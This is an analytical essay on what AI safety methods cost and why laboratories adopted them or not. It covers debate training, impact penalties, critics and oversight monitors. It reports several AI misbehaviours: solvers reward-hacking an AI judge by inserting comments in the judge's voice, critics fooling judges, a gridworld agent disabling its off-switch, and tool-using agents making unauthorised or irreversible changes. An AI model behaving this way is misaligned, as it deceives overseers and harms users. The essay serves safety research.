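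None of these studies trained a model to debate, which is the expensive part of the scheme. Their disappointing results were about accuracy.

Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 as debaters and published an update on the work in 2023. In earlier attempts, the debaters had failed to engage with their opponents or stay coherent for several rounds, so each now wrote one opening argument without seeing its opponent's. A program marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The debater's reward was the judge's preference for its answer over the other one, and the judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

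In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael wrote that earlier debate training had not significantly improved judges' accuracy, and claimed to be the first to show that it could. On 500 new questions, their judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent after 50 training steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67 per cent, so the arguments added about 6 points before training and 11 after it. However, judges did not become clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger, so much of the gain probably came from training the judge. Training a judge requires known answers, which a laboratory would not have for the questions debate is meant to settle.

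The Anthropic update calls reinforcement learning expensive and time-consuming, and the researchers first checked by prompting alone that the models could argue sensibly. But they then went ahead with the training, and the update names a shortage of tasks and data as the biggest bottleneck.

### Flaws that are expensive to find

In theory, debate could also require much more work from an honest debater than from a dishonest one. An honest debater can find a false step by halving the calculation only if it can work out the correct value at each point. Suppose instead that the report on the chemical plant supports its conclusion with 1,000 separate claims, one of them false. An honest debater may know that the plant is unsafe without knowing which claim is wrong, and checking them all could take far more work than writing them did. If it challenges one at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance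 of finding the error.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, described the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) gives an example in which a dishonest debater breaks a simple arithmetic claim into problems about prime numbers and discrete logarithms, which may be practically impossible to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, dealt with a related expense. The original theory of debate put no limit on the debaters' computing. A program with only 100 bits of memory can run for about $2^{100}$ steps, or $10^{30}$, and the honest debater might have had to simulate all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of work even if its opponent has unlimited computing. In the simplest case, for a task that takes $T$ steps and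 $S$ units of memory, the requirements are:

| Resource | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Each honest debater's computing | $O(T \log T)$ |
| The judge's computing | $O(S \log T)$ |
| Human judgements | $O(1)$ |

The letter $O$ means that the limit holds up to a constant factor. If the task takes a million steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 20, so the honest debater does roughly 20 times as much work as the task requires, multiplied by that constant. The number of human judgements does not grow with the task. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model drafts a long legal contract, and a person would have to read only a small, fixed number of sentences to provide the reward for the whole document. They proved similar results for human judgements that vary at random.

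This answers part of the worry about human labour that Irving and colleagues raised in 2018. But the limits apply to a single debate, and a laboratory also needs to know how many debates a model must play before it plays well. The honest debater must also be able to set out its reasoning in steps that people could check if they had enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expected the debate to continue after release, with users trusting an answer unless the opponent found a flaw in it. A company doing this would pay for at least two models' work on every answer, a large performance tax.

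The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. According to Guan and Hou, one model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, and the prover chooses the subclaim whose probability it rates as most wrong. The models continue with that subclaim until they reach something simple enough to check.

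The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. If it can tell that one of the 1,000 claims about the plant is false, but not which one, it can give each a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. A dishonest prover gains almost nothing by choosing a true claim, because the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, and choosing the false claim exposes the error.

The guarantee applies only to stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. An argument that needs all 1,000 claims to be true is not stable. If the errors are independent, the chance that every claim is true is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent, but it rises to 100 per cent if each claim's probability increases by 0.1 percentage points. An honest prover has to find an argument that depends on fewer uncertain claims, and for some true conclusions such an argument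 may not exist.

Guan and Hou tried to train small language models to play this game on QuALITY questions, but the models learned almost nothing. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate it gave probabilities near one half at every stage, even when it was given the passage. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim it was supposed to split. Guan and Hou concluded that incentives that are good in theory may not be learnable in practice. They did not think scale was the only problem, but their largest model had just 8 billion parameters. Training it for 120 rounds took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory, which is a serious obstacle for two university researchers but a very small one for a company that trains commercial models.

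### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In August 2026 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment much closer to what a laboratory would do with a product. They compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. They trained a model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. They chose this setup to imitate a future in which each generation of models supervises the next.

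The models worked on competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues hid these answers from the judge and used them only to measure the effect of training. On its own, the judge could solve about 67 per cent of the validation problems, which the models had not seen in training. The larger model began slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

In the RLAIF version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. Kenton and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each debate. Before any penalties, the solver's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favour and the critic's was the remaining fraction, so six favourable verdicts out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

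RLAIF soon led to reward hacking. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge, or of an imaginary critic, saying that the solution was correct. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

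With debate, the solver's accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also stayed about the same. Kenton and colleagues measured this ability with a correlation that would be zero for a judge who guessed at random. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because once the solver had become good, a judge who approved every solution would be right about three times in four.

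As an approximate ceiling, they also trained the model with rewards based on the correct answers. The peak accuracies on the validation problems were 72.63 per cent for RLAIF, 74.74 per cent for debate and 77.30 per cent for correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between an AI judge's reward and a perfectly accurate one. In absolute terms, the model solved about two more problems in every hundred.

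The 45 per cent is imprecise because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the true ceiling were 75.85 per cent, the bottom of the range Kenton and colleagues gave, debate would have recovered about 66 per cent of the gap. They calculated a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak was higher than RLAIF's, but acknowledged that this was overconfident because they had treated several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

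They considered debate's lasting accuracy more important than its higher peak. A laboratory that has the correct answers can stop RLAIF when accuracy peaks and lose only about two points by not using debate. Without those answers, it cannot tell when the peak has passed, and may release a model that has become worse at its task and better at fooling the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better, and in the other, the solver had to write in short numbered steps. Both worked worse than ordinary RLAIF, so neither provided the benefit of debate with less compute.

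A second round of argument helped only when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. When a second round let the solver reply to the critic, this judge was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge was after one round. A laboratory could therefore use less compute on the judge and more on the debate.

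### The price of the extra training

A customer would pay nothing extra for an answer from the debate-trained model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that only the solver's first response is used in deployment, as Irving and colleagues had planned. All of the added cost therefore comes during development, and the extra training may delay the model's release.

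Training took longer for two main reasons. First, Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower than in RLAIF, so each step changed the model much less. They did this to keep training stable while both players were adapting to each other. Second, only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, because the other half trained it to criticise. When the solver also wrote a reply, each of the three turns got about a third of the batch.

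Kenton and colleagues reported training time as a percentage of each run, not as a number of steps. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through. If progress were proportional both to the learning rate and to the share of the batch that trains the solver, debate would need

$$4 \times 2 = 8$$

times as many steps to get as far as RLAIF. That is only a rough guide, since a model trained at a quarter of the learning rate does not always take four times as long. It also leaves out the cost of writing the critiques and having the judge read them.

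Whether a laboratory could afford such an increase depends on how much reinforcement learning it does. With an eightfold increase, InstructGPT's reinforcement learning would still have used only about 13 per cent as much computing as training GPT-3. But if reinforcement learning takes a fifth of a laboratory's training budget, the same increase would multiply the total by 2.4. Few companies would accept that for two extra correct answers in a hundred, though some might if it prevented a collapse in quality that they could not detect.

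Debate had other drawbacks that are harder to measure in compute. Because one model played both roles, learning to criticise may have interfered with learning to solve. Two separate models would avoid this but use twice as much memory. Debate also made the software more complex and training generally harder.

The experiment worked only because Kenton and colleagues kept the critiques short. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and took away reward from a critic that exceeded them. The results were similar at all three limits.

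Even so, the critic kept using bold type and capital letters, and quibbling over the wording of problems. Prompting it to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it got more reward for attacking them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the ideal critic, like a defence attorney, should argue as hard as possible whatever the truth, and admit that theirs did not meet this standard. The word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. At the chemical plant, 150 words might be enough to say that the relief valve is too small, but not to show how an assumption on page 12 undermines a table on page 80.

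### Three other experiments from 2026

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment outside the large laboratories, described in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained an open 30-billion-parameter model on school competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter judge. As at DeepMind, the solver did better when trained with debate than with the judge alone, but worse than when trained with the correct answers. With a stronger judge, the methods gave much the same results.

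But the critic learned to fool the judge, and the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. In the longer debates, the critic would first agree with the solution and then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver kept improving anyway, apparently because a better solution still had a better chance of winning. The published results come from a single run of each method, and the researchers put more effort into the prompts for debate than for the alternative. Kenton and colleagues add that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited each piece of the model's writing to 768 tokens.

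This is the only one of the 2026 training experiments with a published price. Each step used 512 debates and cost about 2.50 dollars, or half a cent per debate. A run of 100 steps cost 250 dollars, so testing four versions three times each would cost 3,000 dollars. Wells and colleagues warned that a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much. Even then, all twelve runs would cost 30,000 dollars, which is less than one engineer's annual salary.

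Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* describes a substitute for training. For each problem, the researchers had Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then calculated which solution would survive if the solver, or the critic, could pick the best of several attempts. Each problem took more than 52,000 calls to the model and cost about $500, so the 28 problems they used would cost about $14,000 at that rate.

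Arcadia Alignment intended its test as an inexpensive way to try debate before committing to training, but running it on a single problem cost twice as much as an entire run by Wells and colleagues, mostly because it used a stronger commercial model and many critiques. To save money, Arcadia Alignment switched off the model's private reasoning, which affected the quality of the test. Critics sometimes raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge had stopped believing them.

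Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but letting the critic choose its best attempt made no measurable difference. This affects the cost of training, because if an untrained critic is good enough, a laboratory can use the whole batch to train the solver and may not need the lower learning rate. At DeepMind, however, critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave results similar to RLAIF or worse. The two findings may be compatible, since choosing among 10 or 20 solutions tests a critic much less than a long training run, which gives the solver time to find whatever the critic always misses. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of critic under the same conditions for long enough to settle the question.

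Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who wrote *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did no training either. They measured how well a weaker judge could label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, with and without a critic. Their score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. They also recorded how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer for themselves:

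| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judges who checked: one-sided argument | Judges who checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

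The first figure falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but this suggests that debate depends on abilities that weaker models lack. GPT-4's poor performance as a debater in 2023 fits that explanation.

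One critique was as useful as a full debate in these tests. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by between 7 and 10 percentage points. A laboratory that only wants better labels could get that improvement from a single critic, without later rounds or training two models against each other. The tests do not show whether a model trained on such labels would learn to exploit the critic.

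### Whether cost held debate back

For most of the period since 2018, no laboratory had a version of debate that clearly worked. Debate worked best when the judge could not see the text, but someone rating a chatbot's answers is not in that situation. A laboratory applying the adoption test described earlier would have had to expect a small gain from debate, so it could have rejected debate even if it had cost little.

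Cost may still have slowed the research that would have improved those expectations. Reinforcement learning with a capable model was more expensive in 2023 than in 2026, and Anthropic's researchers were careful about when to begin it. But companies were already paying for this kind of training for RLHF, and debate can be tested on models smaller than commercial ones. The published experiments suggest that the bigger obstacles were the models' weakness as debaters and judges and the shortage of suitable tasks.

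In the DeepMind experiment, rewarding correct answers gave a higher score than debate with simpler training, so a laboratory has no reason to use debate on mathematics problems with known answers. Debate would be most valuable for work that no program can mark, such as open-ended research or a safety report on a chemical plant, and the result does not settle whether it is worth using there. Kenton and colleagues regard debate's performance on such tasks as the most important open question, and warn that judges may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive writing in them.

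If debate keeps its advantage on those tasks, laboratories will have to decide whether more reliable training is worth several times as many steps. Cost could then become a reason to reject debate. But it is a poor explanation for their decisions before August 2026, when they were choosing between RLHF, which improved their products, and debate, which had not yet been shown to do so.

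## Experiments with impact measures: lost capability and a missing specification

Impact measures require less from a laboratory than amplification or debate because they need no human judges and no opposing model. The laboratory adds a penalty to the reward and trains the agent as usual. It has to pay for the extra computing, and the agent becomes less capable if useful work has large effects. Someone also has to choose the baseline for measuring those effects and the weight to give them.

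### Two penalties

Krakovna and colleagues called their measure of lost access to other states relative reachability:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state, $S$ is the set of possible states, and $|S|$ is the number of states in it. $R(x; y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot. One version also discounts for delay, so a state ten steps away scores $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. Taking the maximum with zero means that only losses of reachability count.

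In one of their test worlds, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal, loses a point per move, and has to push a box out of its way. The short route leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a longer one pushes it sideways. Suppose the routes take five and seven moves and so earn 45 and 43 points. Suppose also that there are 100 possible arrangements of agent and box, and that the corner push puts 60 of them out of reach and the sideways push 10. If the agent pays the penalty once, with a weight $\beta$ of 10, the totals are:

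$$45 - 10 \times 0.6 = 39 \qquad\qquad 43 - 10 \times 0.1 = 42$$

At any weight above 4, the agent gives up two points of task reward to avoid trapping the box. Above 430, the penalty for even the sideways push exceeds the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent does best by standing still.

Turner and colleagues called their method, which uses other goals instead of other states, attainable utility preservation. The agent's total reward is

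$$r(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The task reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is $r(s,a)$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. $Q_i$ is the future reward available under another goal $i$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Dividing by the second sum expresses the change as a fraction of the reward that would have been available if the agent had done nothing. If the corner push cuts one goal from 10 points to 4 and leaves a second at 10, the fraction is 6/20, or 0.3.

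### Small worlds

Both groups began with gridworlds, simulated worlds with only dozens of states. Krakovna and colleagues found that a poor baseline could make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty at all:

| Baseline | What the agent is compared with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the beginning | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner cannot eat it |
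| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase, collects the reward, and puts it back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty |

The third problem was that the penalty weights were chosen using the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not see. Both penalties did well in the gridworlds with the stepwise baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues had tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each world and kept whichever performed best by those preferences. A laboratory that could measure those preferences would have little need for an impact penalty, because it could train on them directly.

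Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind later tried to save the designer some labour by generating the penalty automatically. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), they rewarded an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, but found that this reward, too, could give the agent a reason to interfere with events around it.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. The agent avoided the side effect in all five and finished the task in four. In the fifth, it could reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch, so the best available result was to accept shutdown and earn nothing, a loss of capability that the penalty was meant to cause. The agent that accepted shutdown had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, while a version without a model disabled the switch.

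They usually used 30 random goals, but five were enough in the world with the box. Agents with a weight $\lambda$ above 1 never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue any other goal, so the fraction in the formula became 1 and finishing was worth $1 - \lambda$.

### A larger world

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a billion states has a billion billion pairs to compare. Krakovna and colleagues accepted that computing the measure exactly was impractical beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation needs only one learned value function for each extra goal.

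*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much harder test, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward by building or removing patterns of cells and might destroy fragile green patterns while doing so. Wainwright and Eckersley thought both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in such a world.

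Six months later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made attainable utility preservation work there with a single extra goal. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. The extra goal was to make that number large. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, and usually 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty. An ordinary agent spent all five million steps on the task. Relative to that agent, the results were:

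| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easiest version | Higher | 28% |
| Removing patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Building patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Each SafeLife trial took 8 GPU-hours with the penalty and 6 without, an increase of a third. If reinforcement learning for InstructGPT had needed a third more computing, the extra would have been about half a per cent of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. No one has shown that the increase would be proportionally the same for a language model, but computing was clearly not a serious obstacle in SafeLife.

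Wainwright and Eckersley suspected that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of a perfect agent but not necessarily of one that is still learning. They guessed that the penalty had helped their agent learn the task. When there were more green cells, however, their agent earned less than the ordinary agent and took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472.

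The gains also varied between experiments. In a second set of trials on the easiest task, the agent kept 98 per cent of the reward but caused just over half of the usual side effects, compared with 28 per cent in the first set. The side-effect score counted only damage to green cells, and the agents played levels they had trained on.

Choosing the settings took some trial and error. A final weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher weights made it stop moving. Using four or eight extra goals gave worse results than using one, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds. But they tuned the settings on one task and reused them on the other three, so the tuning took only modest work.

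### Kokotajlo's prediction

Three months before the SafeLife paper, Kokotajlo had rated impact penalties cost-competitive and fairly date-competitive. He thought they might perform well if AI gradually took over the economy, but very badly in a political struggle between factions, because an adviser to a world leader must have an impact to be useful.

The SafeLife results support his rating on cost, at least for attainable utility preservation. They are also compatible with his view of performance, since the agent lost reward on one task and gained it on others. But SafeLife cannot test the case that worried him, an AI adviser. A SafeLife agent can usually build its patterns without touching the green cells, whereas an adviser's whole task is to change what other people do. Unless a penalty can distinguish good advice from bad, exempting good advice from it also exempts much of the harm that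 bad advice can do.

His rating on date looks too optimistic. Five years later, *Learning to Undo* (2025) still applied a penalty for irreversible actions to agents that store a separate value for every action in every state, a method that is practical only in small worlds.

### What counts as a state for a language model

Both measures require the designer to specify the states of the world, the available actions and the result of doing nothing. The designer can specify all three in a gridworld, but not for a language model answering a question.

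The obvious choice of state is the conversation so far. A model can only add to its answer, so each new word rules out every answer that would have continued differently. With 50,000 possible next words, any choice eliminates 49,999 of every 50,000 continuations of a given length. Relative reachability would therefore penalise "safe" and "unsafe" equally in a report on the chemical plant, and the model could avoid the penalty only by staying silent.

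A useful measure would have to include what happens after the engineer reads the report. No laboratory has a list of the possible outcomes or a simulator that reliably predicts them. Attainable utility preservation doesn't need a complete list, but its agent learned the value of its extra goal through a million steps of trial and error, and nobody can do that with real chemical plants. Doing nothing isn't a neutral baseline either, because if the engineer asks how to stop a leak, not answering may do the most harm.

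In 2020 a laboratory could therefore have afforded the computing for an impact penalty, but it had no definition of one for its main product. The missing definition could be counted as a labour cost, but no one knew how much labour it would take, or whether any amount would be enough. Laboratories did not reject an impact penalty for chatbots because of its price, since they had no working version to reject.

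Such a penalty also might not make a model cautious outside training. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, his web page about the SafeLife paper, Turner now calls it a misconception that reward functions specify goals. He thinks reward changes how a system behaves during training but does not necessarily become what the system pursues.

### The penalty RLHF already uses

RLHF commonly includes a penalty of much the same form. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted an amount for drifting away from the starting model:

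$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score of $r(x,y)$. The model in training produces that answer with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the starting model with probability $\pi_0(y \mid x)$. Training subtracts a penalty of $\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ from the score, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training doubles the probability of an answer, the penalty for that answer is $0.69\beta$. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

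The KL penalty needs no description of the world. Its baseline is the starting model, which only has to be run once on each answer to get the required probability. The same calculation works for any language model and any subject. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that models rewarded for brevity came to prefer shorter constructions quickly without the penalty and more gradually with it.

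However, the penalty measures changes in the model's outputs, not in the world. Suppose the starting model would have deleted a colleague's files to make room for a simulation. A trained model that is equally likely to delete them receives no penalty for doing so, but one that writes a harmless report in an unusual style may receive a large one.

Developers add other penalties when a program can calculate them from the text. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes a penalty for answers that approach the length limit and an extra reward of 0.1 for keeping to one language. Developers are evidently willing to adjust the reward, so the missing specification explains the absence of impact penalties better than cost does.

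### Agents with tools

The specification problem is smaller when a language model operates software, because a program can record the states of files and user accounts, and each use of a tool is a distinct action. Such agents also cause the kind of damage that impact measures were meant to prevent. In the tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine (a simulated computer on a cloud service) and could not restore it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs in which they achieved the goal.

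Recent remedies mostly check an action before the agent takes it instead of training the model on a penalty. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls by whether other calls can reverse them. A call with an exact inverse keeps its full score, one that the agent can only partly make up for gets less, and one with no remedy gets zero. The system blocks calls that score too low. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a registry of how reversible each action is. Looking up an action does not require a model, but writing and reviewing the entries takes human judgement, so most of the cost is labour.

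Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept more of the original idea. They adapted attainable utility preservation by replacing the value functions with scores from several weaker models, called overseers. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

where $U$ is the agent's own rating of the action, $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, and $a_0$ is a cautious default action. The weight $\lambda_t$ goes up after a harmful action and down after a safe one, to keep the rate of harm near a chosen target. This removes the need to find the right weight in advance, but someone or something has to recognise each harmful action.

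They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 moves, the results were:

| Version | Moves with avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
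| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The first reduction in violations did not lower the reward, but the strictest target lowered it by about a quarter. These figures are approximate because rewards varied between runs. In a separate test, the method also kept a deliberately sabotaged coding agent's rate of harm close to the target, but the agent solved fewer problems.

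The method adds computation to every action after release. With about five possible actions per move, five overseers have to produce about 25 scores before the agent acts. The method also still requires labour, because the games had no action equivalent to doing nothing, and Overman and Bayati had to use the action with the fewest violations as the default. Their penalty measures differences in the state of the world only indirectly, through differences in the overseers' opinions. An action that every overseer considers much better than the default is penalised, just as a worse one is.

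A laboratory could now weigh these drawbacks for an agent that uses tools, which it could not do for a chatbot in 2020. But Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls how often harm occurs over many actions.

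## What laboratories adopted after RLHF, and which costs they accepted

After InstructGPT, laboratories replaced many human raters with models, trained models to reason at length before answering, and built systems to monitor their models. Some of these changes cost far more than RLHF. These changes test the four predictions about cost better than InstructGPT does, because InstructGPT was cheap and profitable, and its adoption was therefore consistent with almost any explanation.

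Laboratories publish little about how they train their models, which limits what anyone can conclude from their choices. A research paper may show that a laboratory developed a method, and a system card may mention that a released model used it, but neither usually includes the cost. Anthropic states that it may train on unpublished guidelines and human preference labels, as long as they agree with its constitution for Claude. Outsiders have only begun to get more access. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to show four independent assessors some of its training data and source code. One of them, Apollo Research, plans two public reports, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

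### Models in place of human raters

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, replaces some of the human labels in RLHF with a model's judgements. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. It then trains on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a form of RLAIF, a model compares pairs of answers against a principle, and a reward model trains on its choices. People still judged helpfulness, but a model produced all of the roughly 183,000 harmlessness comparisons.

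At a minute each, those comparisons would have taken people about 3,000 hours, or $150,000 at $50 an hour. Anthropic could have paid that, so its other reasons probably mattered at least as much. Researchers could change what counted as harmful by rewriting a principle and generating new comparisons, without going back to the raters. The trained model was also more likely to explain its objection to a request, where earlier models had been evasive.

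The saving is much larger for agents that work for hours. Kenton and colleagues point out that a single attempt at a task can reach millions of tokens, far too many for people to judge quickly. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take someone 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At the same wage of 50 dollars an hour, reading one attempt of that length would cost 2,500 dollars, and reading 10,000 would cost 25 million dollars. A model priced at 2 dollars per million tokens could read all 10,000 for 20,000 dollars.

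Cost and delay therefore explain why laboratories rely less on human raters. They are also reasons to avoid any version of amplification or debate that involves a person in every training example. But neither scheme requires that. Google DeepMind's 2026 debate experiment used a model as the judge, as RLAIF does, so the price of human labour cannot explain why laboratories adopted AI judges without adopting debate.

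### Critics and marks for each step

A laboratory can also keep human raters and give them a model that critiques the work they rate. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, described CriticGPT, a model that points out mistakes in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, and the researchers used RLHF to train the critic. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, though less often when a person worked with it. OpenAI said it was starting to use such models in its own labelling.

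The critic adds one piece of text to each answer that a rater judges, and customers pay nothing for it. Debate needs a second player that trains alongside the first. In the 2026 tests by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, one critique helped a judge as much as a full debate did, so a laboratory that used only a critic gave up little that anyone had measured. This fits the prediction that laboratories choose the less costly of two methods with similar benefits. The support is weak, however, because a critic is also easier to build, so engineers who ignored cost would have started with one too.

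Process supervision means marking every step of a solution, whereas outcome supervision means marking only the final answer. For another OpenAI paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one reward model on these judgements and another on final answers, then used each to choose from 1,860 attempts at every test problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for the model trained on final answers. They also considered process supervision safer, because it rewards reasoning that people approve of. Since it performed better too, they claimed a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics.

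At an assumed 30 seconds per judgement, the labels would have taken about 6,700 hours and cost 330,000 dollars, which OpenAI could easily afford. But the experiment used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a model to write better ones.

DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps while developing R1 but gave it up. It reported that steps were hard to define in general reasoning and hard to check for correctness, that a learned reward for steps led to reward hacking, and that the advantages were limited compared with the extra computing. DeepSeek instead rewarded final answers that a program could check.

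DeepSeek named computing as one reason for dropping an arguably safer method. But its other reasons concerned whether the method worked, and it might have accepted the same amount of computing if the gain had been larger.

### Reasoning models and the price of an answer

Laboratories have accepted a much higher cost per answer when customers benefited, as they did with reasoning models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, traces the company's confidence in these models to experiments in mid-2023. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that by September 2026 they were a rapidly growing part of the economy.

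A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer writes eleven times as much as a model that gives only the answer, so its answer costs roughly eleven times as much. The version of amplification with a performance tax of 1,000 per cent, in which the released model consulted ten copies of itself before each answer, would cost about the same. Leike's warning about a tax of even 10 per cent does not apply here, because people pay for long reasoning to solve problems that models get wrong when they answer quickly.

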